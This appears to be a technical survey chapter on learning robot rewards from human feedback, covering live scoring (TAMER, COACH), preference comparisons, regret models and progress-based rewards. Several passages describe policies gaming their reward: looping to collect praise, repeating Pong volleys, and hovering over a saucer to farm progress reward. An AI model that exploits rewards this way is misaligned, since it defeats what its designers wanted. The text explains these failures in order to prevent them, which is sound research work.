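A planner, meaning a search program that works out which actions lead to a goal, can label far more steps than people can. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used one to grade about a million steps across some 14,700 puzzles, such as stacking blocks and moving parcels between cities. The planner tries an action, searches for the best way to continue, and assigns one of five grades. The cup examples here are illustrations:

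| Grade | Reward | What the action does | With the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | 0 | Cannot be applied | Grasping through the shut cupboard |
| Dead end | 0.25 | Makes the goal unreachable | Dropping the only cup on a stone floor |
| Backtracking | 0.5 | Forces a return to an earlier state | Closing the cupboard before taking the cup |
| Suboptimal | 0.75 | Valid, but on no optimal plan | Taking an extra step on the way to the saucer |
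| Optimal | 1 | Lies on at least one optimal plan | Opening the cupboard |

Pisano and Navigli used these labels to train models that check written reasoning, not robots. The labels are exact, but only for the world as the planner's rules describe it. If the rules don't mention that cups break, the labels treat dropping one as no worse than putting it down. The reward values are also a choice. An action that can't be carried out scores 0 and one that ruins the task scores 0.25. This suits logic puzzles, but the order should be reversed in a kitchen, because trying an impossible grasp is usually less harmful than breaking a cup.

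Most new robot data combines human and automatic labels. For *HEIR* (2026), a collection of recorded human requests and robot responses, people marked each subtask's type, start and end. GPT-5.6 then wrote the subgoal and its completion condition, and reviewers checked both against the recordings. None of these labels measures how well the robot performed the subtask.

### Two readings of a live score

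While the robot is moving, a rater can press a button for "good" or "bad". Using each press as the reward at that moment and maximising the total with ordinary reinforcement learning often goes wrong, because a policy can find a loop that collects praise repeatedly. For example, an arm that gets +1 for lifting a cup and nothing for putting it back could keep lifting it and putting it back. The methods that follow avoid this by treating each press as a comment on an action rather than a reward to accumulate.

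In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, the learner predicts the score that the rater would give to each action and takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s, a')$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $\hat{H}$ is the learned prediction of the rater's score. The learner does not add up future scores, because it assumes that the rater has already thought about the consequences. It therefore treats a high score for moving towards the cup as a forecast of that action's long-term value. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a deep neural network for the prediction so that the method could learn from images. With 15 minutes of live feedback, it learned to play the Atari game Bowling better than people did.

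TAMER assumes that the same action in the same state deserves the same score throughout training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that people also scored how the learner's behavior had changed. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares, and scored each move from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog either walked straight through the forbidden squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route. In the third round, every participant saw the roundabout route. Its first step received an average score of 9.8 from people who had watched the dog cross the forbidden squares, −18.3 from those who had already seen the roundabout route, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route.

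Their own method, COACH, builds this into the learning. It reads the score as the advantage of the action, meaning how much better the action is than what the current policy would do on average:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$V^\pi$ is again the policy's expected return, here counted from state $s$, and $Q^\pi$ is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ first. Suppose the bad, roundabout and best routes are worth 2, 6 and 10. For a dog that nearly always takes the bad route, the roundabout one has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4. For a dog that has mastered the best route, it has an advantage of 6 − 10 = −4. The score then adjusts the policy directly:

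$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment and $f$ for the score. A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely. No score means no change, so the rater can stop pressing once the robot behaves well.

The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. When a dog already takes the roundabout route, taking it again has an advantage of 0, yet people rated it −18.3 on average. They had probably lost patience or were comparing the dog with the goal they had been asked to teach. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the score equals the advantage, a condition that real raters don't meet.

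MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the two methods on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. Praise could also make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. Suppose a burst of button presses has trained it to predict a score of 10 for staying still near a ball, and it predicts 5 for moving forward. If the rater then praises it for staying still with a single +1, the prediction for staying still falls towards 1, and once it drops below 5 the robot moves forward. COACH doesn't have this problem because it treats any positive score as encouragement. But the comparison had only one rater, a co-author who used training strategies that COACH was designed to exploit. An ordinary user might see a smaller difference.

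### Late presses and the wrong action

A person typically takes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond to what they see. The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it could take another 6 to 24 actions before the rater's feedback arrived. If the learner attaches the score to whatever the robot is doing when the feedback arrives, it often scores the wrong action.

Suppose the arm lowers the cup too fast between 3.0 and 3.5 seconds, then opens its gripper correctly between 3.5 and 4.0 seconds. The rater hears the clatter and presses "bad" at 3.9 seconds. A learning algorithm that ignores the delay applies the rating to the gripper opening instead of the fast descent.

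TAMER's remedy is to spread the score over recent actions, according to how likely it is that the rater meant each one. If an action ran from $t_s$ to $t_e$ and the press came at $t_f$, the weight is

$$w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} p(t)\, dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the assumed probability density of a delay of $t$ seconds. Suppose that all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely, as in the TAMER settings on the TurtleBot. The press at 3.9 seconds then refers to something between 3.1 and 3.7 seconds. The hasty lowering overlaps with 0.4 of those 0.6 seconds and gets a weight of 0.67, while the gripper opening gets 0.33.

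One press still puts some blame on an action that didn't cause the problem, but these errors shrink over many attempts. The gripper also opens after gentle placements, so that action receives some praise, while lowering the cup too fast continues to receive complaints. Spreading feedback across actions can't separate two that always occur together. If the arm moves too fast only after turning its wrist, the wrist turn gets blamed too.

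A wide window is safer when nobody knows the delay, but it requires more feedback to identify the action responsible. Warnell and colleagues used a window of 0.2 to 4 seconds for Bowling. In the cup example, where each action lasts half a second, that window would give the hasty lowering a weight of only 0.13, the same as each of the six actions before it.

COACH instead applies each score to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. On the TurtleBot, this delay was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The influence of an ordinary score halved roughly every 0.45 seconds. The influence of a special score of +4 took nearly four minutes to halve, which let the rater praise a whole sequence of actions at once. The right delay depends on the person and the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found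 that a delay of slightly over one second worked for its raters and simulated tasks. In simulation, showing the robot at double speed also doubles the amount of robot motion that passes before the rater reacts.

### Drawing a curve over a recording

Reaction time matters much less if the rater works from a recording. In reward sketching, which Serkan Cabi and colleagues published in 2020, the rater watches a video of an attempt and draws a curve along its timeline. For the cup, the curve might climb as the fingers close around the handle, stay level during the carry, drop sharply if the cup slips, and peak when the cup stands on the saucer. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such sketches as a coarse alternative to labelling every time step.

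A rater working from a recording can pause, go back and move the drop in the curve to the frame where the slip began. Unlike a live rater, they can also take account of how the attempt ended. An awkward grip may look like a mistake until it turns out to be the only one that lets the cup through a narrow cupboard door. But the robot gets this feedback later, so the rater can't steer the learning as it happens. The height of the curve also depends on one person's idea of how much a grasp is worth, a problem it shares with a single progress score.

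### Turning live scores into comparisons

Another weakness of live scores is that the rater's standards may change during training. Early on, a rater may praise an arm that merely drifts towards the cup, then half an hour later give the same movement a low score. COACH can use this change while the rater is present. The change causes problems for a reward model that must keep guiding the robot after the rater has left, because the model has to fit both scores and ends up predicting a value between them.

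Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, addressed this with data from GUIDE, an earlier project in which 50 people gave continuous live scores from −1 to 1. They looked at clips with similar images and found widely different scores from the same person. They attribute this to drifting standards, though clips that look alike may differ in ways that matter for the task, and late presses would also scatter the scores. Their method works as follows:

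1. Take ten consecutive clips, which cover about five seconds, and assume that the rater's standards did not change during that time.
2. Compare every clip in this window with every other, which gives 45 pairs, and prefer the clip with the higher score.
3. Call the pair a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range.
4. Move the window along by one clip and repeat.
5. Train a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

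Five minutes of feedback contain about 600 clips, and the windows turn these into roughly 5,400 different pairs. The pairs add no new judgements, but they discard the part of each score that depends on the rater's standards at the time. They also discard the direct comparison between the beginning and end of a session, so the model has to infer from chains of overlapping windows whether the robot has improved. The conversion doesn't correct for reaction time either, so if every score arrives one clip late, every comparison is about the wrong clips.

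Ji and Chen tested the reward models in three simulated games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. People guided the learner for five or ten minutes, and then the reward model took over for another 15 to 50 minutes. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, the comparisons led to better policies in all three games than GUIDE's reward model, which predicts the raw scores. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. A second version had each person's reward model vote on every pair and trained a final model on the vote shares. It performed best in both groups, and in two games it beat a reward that experts had written by hand.

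The voting therefore seems to have contributed at least as much as the comparisons, since it made the method much less dependent on who was rating. But voting needs many raters for the same task, which is realistic for a product but not for someone teaching a robot at home. Ji and Chen did not test the method on a physical robot, where an attempt takes longer and a five-second window might show only a slow reach.

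### Whether stepwise feedback is better

The usual argument for stepwise feedback is that it shows the learner where the error is. The TEACh recordings contained about 14 actions each. When an attempt of that length fails, any of the actions could be at fault, and the learner needs many more attempts to find out which, unless a rater marks the faulty one. Pisano and Navigli cite several studies in which feedback on each step improved mathematical reasoning more than feedback on the final answer. These results are suggestive, but robots face a problem that doesn't arise in algebra, because a correct step can still fail for a physical reason such as a wet cup.

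Labelling every action in one of those recordings takes about 14 judgements, while a verdict on the whole recording takes one. Zhang and colleagues call dense human labelling costly, subjective and hard to scale, especially for long tasks with several valid strategies. One alternative is to label progress automatically, though this introduces its own errors.

A more fundamental problem than the cost is that a task can have several valid strategies. Ahn and colleagues describe an instruction to bring a sponge and throw away a can, which the robot could do in either order. A rater with one order in mind may mark the other as wrong. Similarly, the arm might put the cup down halfway, grip it by the handle and carry on. A rater scoring moment by moment would see the cup go down in the wrong place and press "bad", and Pisano and Navigli's scheme would also deduct marks for the detour. Yet the new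 grip may prevent the clatter at the end, and rating only the whole attempt would have left the robot free to discover it. *RoboGPT-R1* makes the related point that a planner can make an early mistake and still recover. Penalizing the mistake heavily could also discourage the recovery.

A fair test would give two groups of raters the same number of hours, have one give verdicts and the other label steps, and compare the robots trained on each. Hariharan and colleagues measured how well language models reproduced the step labels, not whether a robot learned more from the corrected plans. MacGlashan and colleagues, like Ji and Chen, compared different ways of using live scores. These studies can't show whether raters' time is better spent labeling steps than giving verdicts.

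Until there is such a test, it makes sense to combine verdicts on whole attempts with marks on single steps. Raters should judge whether the robot did well by the whole attempt, so that they don't penalise an unusual route that works. If the attempt fails, they can also mark the first error, which takes little extra effort and rules out most of the steps that might have caused the failure. They should mark dangerous moments in every attempt, because a cup that arrives safely on its saucer may still have passed within an inch of somebody's face.

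## Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that a person needs 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short video clips of a robot. At that rate, a person can make roughly 700 to 1,200 comparisons an hour. The brick-stacking arm needed nearly 10 million steps of practice, so the reward model has to predict a reward for the steps nobody judged.

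### Ask, fit, train and ask again

Most later work builds on the loop that Christiano and colleagues used:

1. The current policy makes attempts in simulation. At first its actions are random.
2. The algorithm cuts clips of 1 to 2 seconds from these attempts and pairs them up.
3. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or answers that they can't be compared. The algorithm throws away answers of this last kind.
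4. The algorithm fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
5. Reinforcement learning improves the policy, using the reward model's predictions as the reward. The improved policy then makes the attempts for the next clips.

These stages all run at the same time, so the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human answers did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, collected in under an hour, without a hand-written reward. These results are a little less solid than they look, because each human-trained result on the eight tasks comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves judged the clips for two of the tasks and for the backflip.

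The fifth stage matters because an improving policy reaches situations that its early clips didn't show. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start of training, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

### From one answer to a reward for every step

The reward model gives every step a number $\hat r$, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability, and training minimises

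$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B)} \Big[\mu_A \log \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log \hat P(B \succ A)\Big], \qquad \hat P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} \hat r_t^A - \sum_{t} \hat r_t^B\Big)$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 if the rater chose clip A and 0 if they chose B. For a tie, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are both 0.5.

Suppose the arm lowers the cup gently in clip A and with a clatter in clip B, and the untrained model gives them scores of 1.0 and 1.4. It predicts that a rater will choose A with probability $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 0.40. The rater chooses A, so the loss is $-\log 0.40$, about 0.91. To reduce the loss, the algorithm pushes up the reward of every step in A and pushes down the reward of every step in B, each with a strength of $1 - 0.40 = 0.60$. If the model had already given A a probability of 0.95, the strength would have been 0.05.

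A single choice between two clips doesn't show which moment the rater disliked. As with late button presses, misplaced blame mostly cancels out over many answers, while the learned reward for frames of a hard landing keeps falling because those frames appear mostly in rejected clips. Asking about single frames would locate the fault directly, but Christiano and colleagues found that people need a while to understand what a very short clip shows. They chose the shortest clip length at which viewing time grew in proportion to length.

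To cope with unreliable data, they also trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged the predictions. They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. Without this limit, one mistaken answer on an obvious pair could produce a very large loss and distort the model.

### What comparisons cannot determine

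Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes the total rewards of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preference between them doesn't change. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that the added constant can still change which policy is best if attempts vary in length.

Suppose an attempt with the cup ends as soon as the cup stands on the saucer, or after 150 steps at the latest. A careful placement takes 100 steps and earns a total of 10. A hasty one takes 60 steps and earns 8, and hovering over the saucer until time runs out earns nothing. The table shows the returns, without discounting, for three reward models that differ only by a constant:

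| Constant added to each step | Careful, 100 steps | Hasty, 60 steps | Hovering, 150 steps | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | Place the cup carefully |
| +0.3 | 40 | 26 | 45 | Never put the cup down |
| −0.1 | 0 | 2 | −15 | Rush |

All three models fit a set of equal-length clips equally well, so even an unlimited number of answers would not show which is right. In grid-world tests, Knox and colleagues found that rewards learned this way performed "catastrophically poorly" unless they corrected for the problem. Christiano and colleagues pick a constant by shifting the predicted rewards to an average of zero, but no rater's answer supports that choice over another.

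The simplest fix is to make every attempt the same length. The cup episode would run for all 150 steps even if the cup landed earlier, and the arm would have to leave it alone for the remaining steps. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes for a different reason, which was that ending an episode when the robot falls over reveals part of the task. Comparing whole attempts of different lengths would also help, because the constant would no longer cancel out.

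Comparisons can also fail to show how bad a bad outcome is. Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins some amount. If the win is worth 11, the gamble is better on average than the safe action, and if it is worth 9, the gamble is worse. A rater who never makes mistakes ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases, so the answers are identical. In practice, raters' inconsistency helps show the size of a difference, since they split more evenly over small differences than over large ones. But hardly anyone would prefer a scalded guest to a slow delivery, and when the answers are unanimous, the model learns only that the difference is large. It could easily set the difference too low to deter a policy from taking the risk.

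Some of what a reward penalises isn't visible in the clips. The standard rewards for the simulated robots penalised strong motor torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because people can't see torque in a video. If the true reward had included the penalty, the model could have learned very little about it from the raters' answers.

### Summed reward or regret

The loss above assumes that people prefer whichever clip contains more reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. They call this shortfall regret. If actions have predictable results, it is

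$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy would earn from state $s$, and $s_0$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the first and last states of the clip.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the cup is ten steps from its saucer. In clip A the arm moves two steps closer, and in clip B it moves two steps away. Most people would surely pick A, but both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward formula gives each a probability of 0.5. The regret of A is $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$ and that of B is $-10 - (-2 - 12) = 4$, so the regret formula gives A a probability of 0.98.

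The formulas also differ on luck. When results depend on chance, regret becomes

$$\text{regret}(A) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Each term in the regret is the advantage from COACH with its sign reversed, calculated for the best policy instead of the learner's current one. If an arm swings a full cup past a guest's head and misses by luck, the summed reward may be high because nothing went wrong, but the regret is also high because the swing was a bad decision. It is safer if raters judge the decision rather than the outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either, and that training or question design could influence which they judge.

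To test the two formulas on people, the researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them the dollar value of a delivery van's moves on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and each ordinary step cost a dollar or two. After dropping people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. Summed reward typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 0.54, and regret gave it about 0.57. Neither formula predicted people well, but regret did somewhat better. Learning with regret also produced near-optimal policies more often from small samples, although both formulas succeeded with enough data.

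This is reasonable evidence against summed reward, but it comes from a grid where participants had learned the exact value of everything. The van's moves also had predictable results, so the test didn't cover outcomes that depend on luck. To judge by regret, raters must be able to recognise the best available behaviour, which is harder with a robot arm.

The choice of formula matters most for short clips. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the two formulas agree when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the attempt, provided that actions have predictable results. This is another reason to compare whole attempts from matching starts, as RoboArena's raters do. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), summed reward is still appealing because it makes learning a reward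 simpler and much research already relies on it.

### Training the policy without a reward model

Regret is awkward to compute, because it depends on the best policy, which nobody has yet. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turn this into a shortcut. They use a form of reinforcement learning that also pays the policy for keeping its actions varied. In this form, the advantage of an action under the best policy equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets how much variety is worth. Replacing the advantage in the regret formula gives

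$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^A \mid s_t^A) - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^B \mid s_t^B)\Big)$$

The formula contains no reward, so the algorithm can fit the policy to the raters' answers directly. Suppose the arm can lower the cup slowly or quickly, a clip lasts one step, and $\alpha$ is 1. If raters choose the slow descent 80% of the time, the policy learns to lower the cup slowly 80% of the time. With a smaller $\alpha$, it chooses the slow descent more often. The added constant is also no longer a problem, because the probabilities of all the actions must sum to 1 and so cannot all increase together.

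Many policies can fit a limited set of clips equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the clips. Hejna and colleagues therefore give less weight to the rejected clip in each comparison, which makes the policy prefer actions that appear in the data.

They tested the method on six simulated arm tasks, starting from policies that succeeded about half the time. Given exact object positions and one comparison per pair of clips, it beat a standard method with a separate reward model on five of the six. From camera images, the two were about equal unless there were many comparisons per clip, but the new method trained in 10.2 hours and the standard one in 16.5. However, a program made the comparisons by calculating regret, so they were bound to fit the method's main assumption.

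Results with human answers were mixed. The method was tested on four sets of recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots. It was clearly best on one, about level with the leader on another and well behind on a third, where it scored 48 and two methods with reward models scored 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the single person who labelled the third set followed rules fixed in advance, which regret may not describe.

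*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the same idea to train policies for safety. Without a reward model, however, an engineer has no separate score to check for mistakes, and the policy can't use the simulator's millions of unlabelled attempts unless something else scores them.

### Letting raters name what they compare

In all these methods, raters judge which clip is better overall. Torne and colleagues instead have raters watch two full attempts side by side and compare them on several aspects, called axes. For a robot plating toast with a spatula, raters typed their own axes, such as speed, hygiene and whether the toast stayed intact. Across 295 pairs, they used 41 labels, many of them synonyms, and made over 1,477 separate judgements.

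One reward model handles every axis. It is a VLM that receives the camera images along with a question of the form "What is the score for speed?", and it scores the attempt as

$$r(\tau, l) = \sum_{i} g(o_{1:i},\, l)$$

where $l$ is the name of the axis and $o_{1:i}$ is everything the cameras have recorded up to moment $i$. Including the history lets the model take account of what came before, such as whether the robot had already dropped the toast. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each axis separately and leaves out ties. Since the axis is ordinary text, the model can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same.

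The policy doesn't maximise these scores. It learns to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, and each attempt's scores are part of its instruction:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t \mid s_t,\, l_1, r(\tau, l_1), \dots, l_K, r(\tau, l_K)\big)$$

An instruction might be "put the toast in the plate, speed: 0.5, hygiene: −2.1", with each score given in standard deviations from the average. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for high scores on every axis. Torne and colleagues then collect new attempts, have raters judge them and retrain both networks.

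The experiments covered four tasks on a real robot arm, with 20 runs of each policy per task. Plain imitation learned from the original demonstrations, and filtered imitation also learned from the robot's own successful attempts. Two other policies learned from overall preferences, one using the same number of pairs and the other using roughly the same number of labels.

| Task | Plain imitation | Filtered imitation | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, similar labels | Separate axes |
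|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 68% | 65% | 64% | 77% | 94% |
| Plate toast | 15% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Fold shorts | 10% | 25% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 33% | 29% | 43% | 19% | 81% |
| Average | 31% | 37% | 33% | 34% | 75% |

The reported gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between 75% and the 37% achieved by filtered imitation, the runner-up. The cube task inflates this gain because there were three bowls and the imitation policies apparently had no information about which one the operator wanted, so they would pick the right one by chance about a third of the time. Without that task, the gain is 33 points, which is still large.

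The simulated results are less one-sided. In a task of putting bread and a can into the right boxes in the right order, training on separate axes gave a success rate of 84%, against 79% for training on overall preferences with a matching number of labels. The standard errors were 9 and 6 points, so the difference could easily be noise. The other task was to put a nut on the right-hand of two pegs. The demonstrations were fast or slow for the left peg but only slow for the right. The policy trained on separate axes combined speed with the choice of the right peg, and reached it faster than any demonstration had. When set to use the left peg, this policy always succeeded. The policies trained on overall preferences also succeeded in at least 96% of trials, but took over 50% longer.

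Another simulation baseline used the same reward model but averaged its axes into one score to weight the imitation. It succeeded in only 18% of trials with the bread and the can. Asking raters about separate axes is therefore probably not enough if training then averages them, though this baseline also changed how the policy learned.

Each real task took between 239 and 325 pairs, and the simulated tasks took between 70 and 100. Each label took a little over half as much time as an overall preference, because the rater watches a pair once and answers several questions about it. A pair with five axes therefore takes about 2.7 times as long as a pair with a single question. The number of labels was matched to the number of overall preferences except for shorts, where each pair had ten axes and collecting as many overall preferences would have taken too long.

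The evidence for asking raters separate questions is stronger than the evidence for having them name the axes themselves. The appendix lists the axes for the table, shorts and cube tasks as predefined, although another passage describes raters inventing new ones for the shorts as the folding improved. Toast is therefore the only real-robot task in which raters clearly named their own axes, and no experiment compared free naming with a fixed list.

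Torne and colleagues acknowledge that people's judgements are expensive, that someone has to choose which scores to request, and that the policy can use only a fixed set of axes. The last limitation affects safety. Raters judged the table-setting robot on care and on damage to its surroundings, but the sample instruction covers only where the four items go and how formal the setting is, so an operator using that instruction can't ask for care. SayCan's raters removed unsafe recordings before training. This policy also learns from low-scoring attempts, so it may reproduce rough handling if someone requests the wrong score.

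### Choosing which pairs to show

With a few hundred answers to spend, it matters which pairs people see. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which their three reward models disagreed most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) names expected information gain as the ideal. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, write it as

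$$I = H(\text{answer} \mid \text{query}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{query}, \text{reward})\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the algorithm is about the answer. The second is how unsure the person would be, averaged over the rewards they might have in mind.

Suppose the algorithm can't tell whether a household cares more about speed or quiet. If it shows two almost identical placements of the cup, the rater will be guessing. The algorithm's uncertainty about the answer and the rater's own uncertainty are then both 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Alternatively, it could show a fast, noisy placement and a slow, quiet one. A rater who prefers speed would choose the first with probability 0.95, and one who prefers quiet would choose it with probability 0.05. The algorithm's uncertainty is again 1 bit, but the rater's is only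 0.29, so the gain is 0.71 bits. Questions like the second also tend to be easier to answer.

The calculation covers only the algorithm's candidate rewards. If none of them accounts for the heat of the tea, the calculation will assign no value to a pair of trajectories that differ only in how close the cup comes to someone's arm.

### From a choice to a sentence

A choice between two attempts gives at most 1 bit of information, however well an algorithm picks the pair. Hirota and colleagues instead show the person one attempt and let them say how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". This feedback indicates how to improve the attempt as well as how the person judged it, and the person has to watch only one video.

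Before this can work, the system has to learn what such phrases mean for a robot's motion. Hirota and colleagues train one network to turn an attempt into a list of numbers, $\phi$, and another to turn a phrase into a list of the same length, $\psi$. Their training data are pairs of attempts with a phrase describing the difference, and the networks learn to make $\phi_B - \phi_A$ point the same way as $\psi$. If someone then watches an attempt with the cup and says "put it down more gently", $\phi + \psi$ represents an imagined, gentler attempt. The reward model learns two things from the remark:

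- The imagined attempt is better than the real one.
- It is also better than the attempts that other remarks, such as "move faster", would have produced. The person could have said any of those and chose this one.

The second inference is what a yes-or-no answer lacks, since it shows which fault matters most.

In a study with ten participants and a real arm picking up a spoon in a toy kitchen, rewards learned from remarks received ratings 23.9% higher on average than rewards learned from comparisons, and learning from remarks was 11.3% more time-efficient. In a separate study of ten people, choosing attempts by information gain instead of at random raised ratings by 8.31%. Both groups were small, and the vocabulary was narrow, with training phrases built around three features: the arm's speed, its distance from a pan and how well it picked up the spoon. In simulation, the networks matched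 new phrases to the right direction of change about 83% to 85% of the time, so roughly one remark in six could teach the reward model the opposite of what the person meant.

A general-purpose language model can take over interpreting written feedback. In *From Words To Rewards* (2026), Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi used one to turn written criticism into good or bad labels for individual squares on a grid, where 26 participants taught an agent to follow a hidden path. After four rounds, written feedback had brought the agent closer to the path than pairwise choices had, since such choices can only rank what the agent has already done. In the early rounds, written feedback even beat exact, automatic feedback on every square the agent visited, because a person can write "go above the clock" about a square the agent has never tried.

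That advantage depended on telling people how to phrase their remarks. Without guidance, one participant wrote "Follow the gray path until you reach the star", but only the participants could see the path and the star. Someone teaching a robot arm to serve tea could make the same mistake by asking it to avoid "the good cups" when it can't tell which cups those are.

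## Turning progress judgements into a reward for every step

Suppose the arm closes its fingers a centimetre too high on the cup's handle at step 40, and the cup slips out at step 110. The rater marks the attempt "failed". A learner given only this label makes every action in the attempt less likely, including the many that were fine. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. As with late button presses, the misplaced blame averages out over enough attempts, but a physical robot may need days to make that many.

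One remedy is to estimate at every moment how much of the task is done and reward the robot for progress. Engineers then have to decide where the progress labels come from and how to convert progress into reward. A poor conversion can make a policy worse even if the labels are perfect.

### Where the labels come from

Elapsed time is the easiest label to produce because nobody has to mark anything. In a successful demonstration of $T$ steps, step $t$ gets a progress score of $t/T$. If one person steers the arm through the cup task in 100 steps and grasps the cup at step 60, the grasp gets a score of 0.6. If a second person grasps the cup at step 20 and finishes at step 60, the same grasp gets 0.33.

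The method also requires knowing when the task ended, and operators often keep recording after that. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) inspected ten recordings from each of their data sources to find the usual end point, which ranged across sources from 70% to 100% of the recording's length. Failed attempts are a bigger problem, because scoring progress by elapsed time would give the last frame full marks even if the robot had dropped the cup.

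Marking the boundaries between stages accounts for differences in pace. In the general method Zhang and colleagues describe, people mark a few boundaries and software fills in the scores between them. If a grasp counts as 0.5, it gets that score in both demonstrations, and the halfway point of each approach gets 0.25. SARM, a reward model for long tasks that Qianzhong Chen and colleagues published in 2025, uses labels of this kind. This labelling takes less work than reward sketching, but someone still has to choose the grasp's score, and scores within a stage still depend on elapsed time.

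In a third approach, the model receives an earlier and a later image and predicts how far the task moved forwards or backwards between them, without rating either on an absolute scale. VLAC, from 2025, outputs a number between −1 and 1. Robo-Dopamine, from the same year, predicts similar "hops" and can also use images of the starting scene and the goal. The training labels for such pairs often come from the time between two frames of a demonstration, so the operator's pace affects them too. Errors can also accumulate when software adds up the predicted changes. If each of 100 comparisons is too high by 0.005, the total is too high by 0.5, which is half the task.

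Some methods avoid progress labels by using a general-purpose VLM. GVL shows the VLM the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks for the progress in each, so the model can't just give each frame a higher value than the last. TOPReward asks the VLM whether the attempt completes the task and uses the probability it assigns to the answer "true" as the score.

### Levels, gains and signed changes

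Now suppose the progress score is perfect. It rises by 0.01 a step and reaches 1 when the cup stands on the saucer. The attempt ends there, or after 150 steps at the latest. A clean attempt takes 100 steps. In a clumsy one, the arm drops the cup at 0.6, falls back to 0.3, picks the cup up again and finishes at step 131. In a third, it stops at 0.9, with the cup just above the saucer, and hovers until time runs out. The table shows the total reward without discounting:

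| What each step pays | Clean | Clumsy | Hovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level of progress | 50.5 | 64.5 | 95.0 |
| Gains only | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Signed changes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Rewarding the level of progress at every step makes hovering by far the best policy, because finishing the task ends the rewards. If every attempt ran for all 150 steps, the clean attempt would get another 50 steps at full progress, for a total of 100.5. That is only about 6% more than the total for hovering, so a modest risk of dropping the cup on the way down could still make hovering the better choice.

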